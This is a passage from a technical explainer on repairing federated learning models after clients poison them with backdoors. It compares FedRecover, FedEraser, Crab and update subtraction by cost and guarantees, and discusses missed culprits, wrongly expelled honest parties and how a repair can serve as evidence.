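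It isn't clear whether the two missed clients caused the remaining 5.6%. The target inputs in this attack are unusual photographs, and a clean model would probably give some of them the target label by mistake, but Jia and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The attack was also weak to begin with, so this test can't show how well retraining removes a strong backdoor when a few malicious clients are missed.

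Retraining repeats all 1,500 rounds of the original training, which would put a heavy load on phones with small batteries. Restoring an earlier copy of the model is also difficult, because the server usually doesn't know in which round the attack began.

### Estimating the updates with FedRecover

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) has the server do most of the retraining itself. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update from every round. After the investigation, it discards the accused clients' updates, returns to the initial model and repeats the rounds. In most rounds, it estimates what each remaining client would have sent.

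The old updates can't be reused as they are. Hospital H computed its round 100 update from a model that G had already influenced, and it would have sent a different update if it had started from a clean model. When Cao and colleagues replayed the stored updates unchanged, the resulting models were little better than random guessing.

FedRecover therefore corrects each old update for the difference between the two models:

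$$\hat g_t^{(i)} = \bar g_t^{(i)} + \tilde H_t^{(i)}\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

The bars mark the original training and the hats mark the repair, so $\bar g_t^{(i)}$ is the update that client *i* sent in round *t*, and $\hat w_t - \bar w_t$ is the gap between the repaired and the original model. In this method an update is the gradient of the client's loss, so the server subtracts it. $\tilde H_t^{(i)}$ approximates the client's Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each parameter. If the server had the exact average of the Hessian along the straight line between the two models, the formula would give the exact update.

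The full Hessian is too big to use, since a model with 270,000 parameters would have one with 73 billion entries. The server instead uses L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates the product of the Hessian and the gap between the two models from a few past observations. Each observation comes from a round in which the client sent a real update during the repair, so the server knows both the difference between the two models and the difference between the client's two gradients.

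Suppose the model has a single parameter. In an earlier round, the repaired model's parameter was 0.1 below the original's, and hospital H's gradient was 0.05 lower at the repaired model than at the original. The gradient therefore changes by 0.5 for each unit of the parameter. In the current round, the original model was at 2.0, the repaired one is at 1.8, and H originally sent 0.30. The estimate of H's gradient at the repaired model is 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.20.

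Errors in these estimates accumulate, so by default the server requests exact updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. It also requests an exact update from a client whenever an entry of the estimate is larger than a threshold, which the server sets from the largest values in the original updates.

The MNIST training had 2,000 rounds. The scheduled requests cover 222 of them, or 11%, so a client can avoid at most 88.9% of the work. In a test with a backdoor attack, every client avoided between 88.5% and 88.9%, so the server almost never had to request an extra update in response to an abnormal estimate.

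The estimates matter more than these few exact rounds. The table compares FedRecover with a variant that skips the estimated rounds, on models poisoned by a backdoor attack. Both save the clients 89% of the work.

| Aggregation rule | Test error, exact rounds only | Test error, FedRecover | ASR, exact rounds only | ASR, FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 52% | 6% | 18% | 0% |
| Median | 68% | 10% | 8% | 1% |
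| Trimmed mean | 61% | 9% | 15% | 1% |

In a harder case, 40 of the 100 clients were malicious and the backdoor worked on every target input. Both FedRecover and full retraining reduced the ASR to 1% with a test error of 7%. Cao and colleagues also tested clothing images, shopping records and movement data from the phones of 30 people, and FedRecover's models were about as accurate as retrained ones. The savings shrank when the clients' labels were more skewed and the attack was untargeted, because more estimates looked abnormal and the server had to request exact updates from clients more often.

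Clients can also shorten full retraining by doing more local work in each round. With 50 batches per round instead of one, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, but the clients did more than 30 times as much computation. A consortium of hospitals with good machines might accept the extra computation, but most phone owners would not.

Cao and colleagues prove that the repaired model stays close to the retrained one under several assumptions. The server uses FedAvg, it has excluded every culprit, each estimate is off by at most *M*, and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards from a single lowest point like a bowl. If both models start from the same point, the distance between them never exceeds

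$$\frac{\eta M}{1 - \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ measures how strongly the bowl curves. For a small learning rate this is about $2M/\mu$, so better estimates bring the models closer in direct proportion. The loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so for real models the experiments are the only support.

Unlike FLForensics, FedRecover as published needs the updates from every round, so a consortium that wants to use both has to plan before training to store them all.

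A server with its own clean data can also continue training the poisoned model on that data. On MNIST, this needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and it did much worse when the examples had a different mix of labels from the clients' data.

### Recalibrating old updates with FedEraser

An earlier method came from privacy law. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, wanted a model to forget a client who had withdrawn its data, and they mention poisoned data as another use. Their method, FedEraser, stores the clients' updates at regular intervals, by default every second round. To remove a client, the server starts again from the initial model and works through the stored rounds. In each one, the remaining clients train briefly on the repaired model, and the server combines the result with the old update:

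$$\tilde U = \|U\|\,\frac{\hat U}{\|\hat U\|}$$

The calibrated update has the length of the stored update $U$ and the direction of the new update $\hat U$. Suppose hospital H once sent (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and its short new training gives (0.08, 0.06), which has length 0.1. The server then uses (0.4, 0.3).

FedEraser has the clients do half the usual local training in half the rounds, so the repair should take a quarter as long as retraining. With 20 clients, it was between 3.4 and 4.8 times faster. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser took about 12.5 minutes and reached 56.2% accuracy, while retraining took about 50 minutes and was half a point more accurate. Adding up the old updates without calibrating them took a fraction of a second but reached only 40.8%.

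In these tests, Liu and colleagues removed a client's ordinary data and did not poison any model. They checked the removal with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether particular records were in the training data. The attack did about as poorly on FedEraser's models as on retrained ones. That is good evidence for privacy, but a model can reveal nothing about individual records and still contain a backdoor.

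The interval between stored rounds affects how much of the removed client's influence remains. Storing only every tenth round made FedEraser 12 times as fast as retraining, but the repaired models classified that client's data more accurately. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the client's influence had survived. On the shopping records, however, test accuracy rose by almost as much, so the model may simply have been better.

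### Crab's selective storage and rollback

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, base their method, Crab, on the observations that some rounds change the model much more than others and that malicious clients have done little damage early in training. Crab divides training into windows, each ending when the loss has fallen by 10%. From each window, the server keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. From each of those rounds, it keeps the 70% of client updates closest in direction to the combined update. In their tests, with 20 clients and 40 rounds, the server kept 336 of 800 updates.

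After the investigation, the server measures how much the accused clients' stored updates influenced each stored model. It returns to the latest model for which this influence is below a threshold, set at 30% of the honest clients' accumulated influence. The honest clients then go through the remaining stored rounds, and the server calibrates their updates as in FedEraser.

The repair could start between the fifth and seventh rounds when few clients were malicious, and at the second or third when half of them were. If these numbers count the 24 stored rounds, the clients repeat 17 to 22 rounds instead of 40. Most of the saving comes from repeating fewer rounds.

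| Dataset | Full retraining | FedEraser | FedRecover | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.47 s | 1.56 s | 2.67 s | 0.68 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.25 s | 5.51 s | 8.93 s | 4.68 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.14 s | 12.06 s | 15.14 s | 11.64 s |

On CIFAR-10, a round of Crab is only 4% faster than a round of retraining. FedRecover looks slowest because the server's estimates take time. It was built to reduce the clients' work, which these figures don't separate from the server's. The comparison also doesn't suit FedRecover well because its default 20 warm-up rounds would take up half of a 40-round training run. Jiang and colleagues found FedRecover's training curve unstable and say that Crab loses only a little performance in exchange for its savings.

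In Crab, "certified" means that there is an upper limit on the distance between its model's parameters and those of a retrained model. The limit assumes that the loss is smooth and the gradients are bounded, but not that the loss is convex. It grows with the number of rounds and with the gap between the rollback model's loss and the lowest possible loss. Limiting the distance between parameters also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone, unless that distance is very small.

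The server stores updates only from the clients that agree most with the combined update. This may be a weakness against backdoors, because a client teaching the model a backdoor may agree less than the others. With 20 clients, the server drops six in every stored round, enough to leave out all five attackers in the tests where a quarter of the clients were malicious. The original training still averaged in every client's update, so the server could underestimate the damage and return to a model that already has the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues argue, however, that the clients missing from the record had a negligible effect. The missing updates would also weaken any investigation that relies on the record.

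### Newer methods for removing a client

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to reduce what the server has to keep or what the clients have to do. *FedTrident* (2026), which studies the classification of road conditions, subtracts the attacker's past contributions from the finished model. If the server averaged *M* clients in each round, the simplest version is

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M}\sum_t g_t^{(a)}$$

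where $g_t^{(a)}$ is the update that attacker *a* sent in round *t*. This takes almost no time and needs nothing from the other clients. The server could even keep a single running total for each client instead of the whole history.

The subtraction ignores how the other clients reacted. In the example from the first section, three clients sent +0.3, +0.1 and −1.0, and the parameter fell from 2.0 to 1.8. Subtracting a third of −1.0 gives 2.13, while averaging the two honest updates would have given 2.2. In the next round, the honest clients start from 1.8 and send larger upward updates to make up for the attack. If the server later removes the attacker's update but keeps these larger ones, the parameter may end up too high. Such errors can add up over hundreds of rounds. *FedTrident* includes a correction term for this dependence, then simplifies it.

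Other methods build on FedRecover. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) repairs the model window by window during training, using stored updates and L-BFGS. After a start-up phase, clients no longer have to send updates. The method can't estimate anything if the server identifies the malicious client in the first window, because there are no earlier values. *PDLRecover* (2025) addresses a privacy problem in FedRecover, whose record exposes every client's history to a curious server, and extends the repair to training without a central server. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) treats the repair as unlearning the malicious clients. It assumes the list of those clients is correct, so any mistake in the list carries over to the repair.

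The main methods differ in what they need and what they promise.

| Method | What the server must have stored | What the remaining clients must do | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Nothing | Train again in every round | Nothing from the excluded party remains |
| FedRecover | All shared models and updates | Send exact updates in 11% to 14% of rounds on MNIST and shopping records | Closeness to retraining, for bowl-shaped losses |
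| FedEraser | Updates from every second round | Half the usual training in each stored round | No limit on the distance, only test results |
| Crab | 42% of updates, with their shared models | Full local training from the rollback point | A limit that grows with the number of rounds |
| Subtraction | The accused party's total contribution | Nothing | An approximation that keeps the others' reactions |

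Ten hospitals with good machines can probably manage full retraining, which is also the only one of these repairs that works under secure aggregation. FedRecover is a better fit for a large network of phones if the server stored the full training history. Many phones may have left since training, however. The server can still estimate their updates by correcting the stored ones, but it can't ask them for the exact updates that keep those estimates accurate.

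### Repair after pooled private training

With pooled private training, the servers can retrain without an owner's data if the other owners still have theirs, but this is slow under MPC. If a pass over the data takes about as long as in Camel's preparation, retraining on CIFAR-10 without one of ten owners would take around 16 days with semi-honest servers and two months with malicious ones.

Approximate unlearning, used earlier to find culprits, can also repair the model. The servers already have one adjusted model per owner, and the one adjusted to remove G's influence could replace the deployed model immediately. By the formula given earlier, this is enough if G acted alone. If G had an accomplice, the servers would have to unlearn both together in a new run. The adjustment also replaces the label on each of the culprit's correctly labelled images with an equal share of every label, so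 the model may become less certain about similar images from other owners.

### When a culprit remains

Every repair described here depends on how accurately the investigation identified the malicious clients, because any it missed will take part in the retraining and can poison the new model.

Cao and colleagues tested this by leaving up to half of the malicious clients undetected. Under the untargeted Trim attack, FedRecover's error was almost the same as that of full retraining, except with FedAvg when at least 40% of the malicious clients went undetected. However, the retrained model also included the undetected clients, so the errors could be similar because both models were equally poisoned.

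Another experiment tested a backdoor attack in which the remaining attackers multiplied their updates by a larger factor to make up for the expelled ones. The attack success rate stayed low. But this test used the trimmed mean, which drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values of each parameter. If half of the 20 attackers remain, it can drop all ten of their values for each parameter, whereas FedAvg would include those values in its average.

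Cao and colleagues attribute these results to the missed clients sending new updates in only a few rounds. This can't be the whole explanation, because in all other rounds the server starts from the same clients' stored updates, which were also malicious. The Hessian adjusts those updates for the change in the model but doesn't remove the poison.

A missed culprit is most dangerous in a small group. If a consortium of ten hospitals expels G but not its accomplice H, H's share of the group rises from one in ten to one in nine. Fenaux and colleagues showed in tests that a small number of malicious clients can defeat a defence, so H alone could be enough. The consortium should retrain with a strong defence in place even if it is sure it has found every culprit.

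### When an honest party is expelled

Expelling an innocent party leaves the real culprit in place, and the model loses whatever it could learn only from the innocent party's data.

Cao and colleagues also expelled up to half of the honest clients, and FedRecover again matched a model retrained without those clients. The MNIST clients' labels were moderately skewed, with ten clients for each label, so if the expelled clients were spread across the labels, the remaining ones could replace most of their data.

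In practice, false accusations are more likely to fall on clients that hold many examples of the target label. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the ten clients in the target label's group are a tenth of all clients but hold half of the training images with that label. If they were all expelled, the repaired model could do badly on that class, even though the investigation would seem to have made few mistakes.

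The effect is extreme when the removed party is an honest outlier, such as the only hospital with scans of sarcoidosis. Without that hospital, the model can't recognise the disease. If 50 of 10,000 test scans show it, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. The consortium should therefore compare accuracy for each label before and after the repair.

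Expelling a malicious client usually means losing some genuine data as well. If an intruder poisoned an honest hospital's data, the consortium could let the hospital return once someone has checked its records.

### What the repair adds to the evidence

The investigator can also use the repaired model to test the accusation, by running the original target inputs through it, along with new scans that carry the trigger if there is one. If the wrong answers disappear, the case against the accused party is stronger. If they remain, either another source of the poison is still present or the accused party was innocent.

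An investigator can calculate how much each result should change their mind. Suppose that before the repair they give a 50% chance that G acted alone, a 20% chance that it had an accomplice with the same poison, and a 30% chance that it is innocent. The mistake disappears from 95% of retrained models if G acted alone, from 5% if it had an accomplice, and from 20% if it is innocent, because the scan is a borderline case.

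| Result after retraining without G | G acted alone | G had an accomplice | G is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake disappears | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| The mistake remains | 5% | 42% | 53% |

The chance that G is guilty, alone or with help, rises from 70% to 89% if the mistake disappears. If the mistake remains, the chance falls only to 47%, and if G is guilty, it most likely had an accomplice. This result alone isn't enough to clear G. Repeating the training with other random seeds reduces the effect of luck but can't distinguish an innocent G from one with an accomplice.

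Removing several parties at once shows only whether the group includes a culprit. When Jia and colleagues excluded 18 accused clients, the ASR fell by two-thirds, but it would have fallen by much the same amount if one of the 18 had been innocent. An investigator can test each party by adding the accused back one at a time. If four hospitals are under suspicion, the investigator trains one model without any of them and four more that each include one of them. In the idealised analysis by Rose and colleagues, any single culprit is enough to bring the backdoor back, so this test would expose every accomplice. In practice, one party's share of the poison may be too small to do so, so a party isn't proven innocent if the backdoor doesn't return.

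How much this test shows depends on the kind of repair. If the mistake remains after Crab's rollback, the rollback model may already have had the backdoor. Subtracting the accused client's updates gives only weak confirmation, because to a first approximation it changes the loss on the target input by the product of the gradient and those updates. This is close to how FLForensics calculated the score that led to the accusation, so an error in the stored updates would distort both the score and the test. Full retraining uses none of the stored updates, so it is the best independent check, although it would still implicate the only hospital with sarcoidosis scans.
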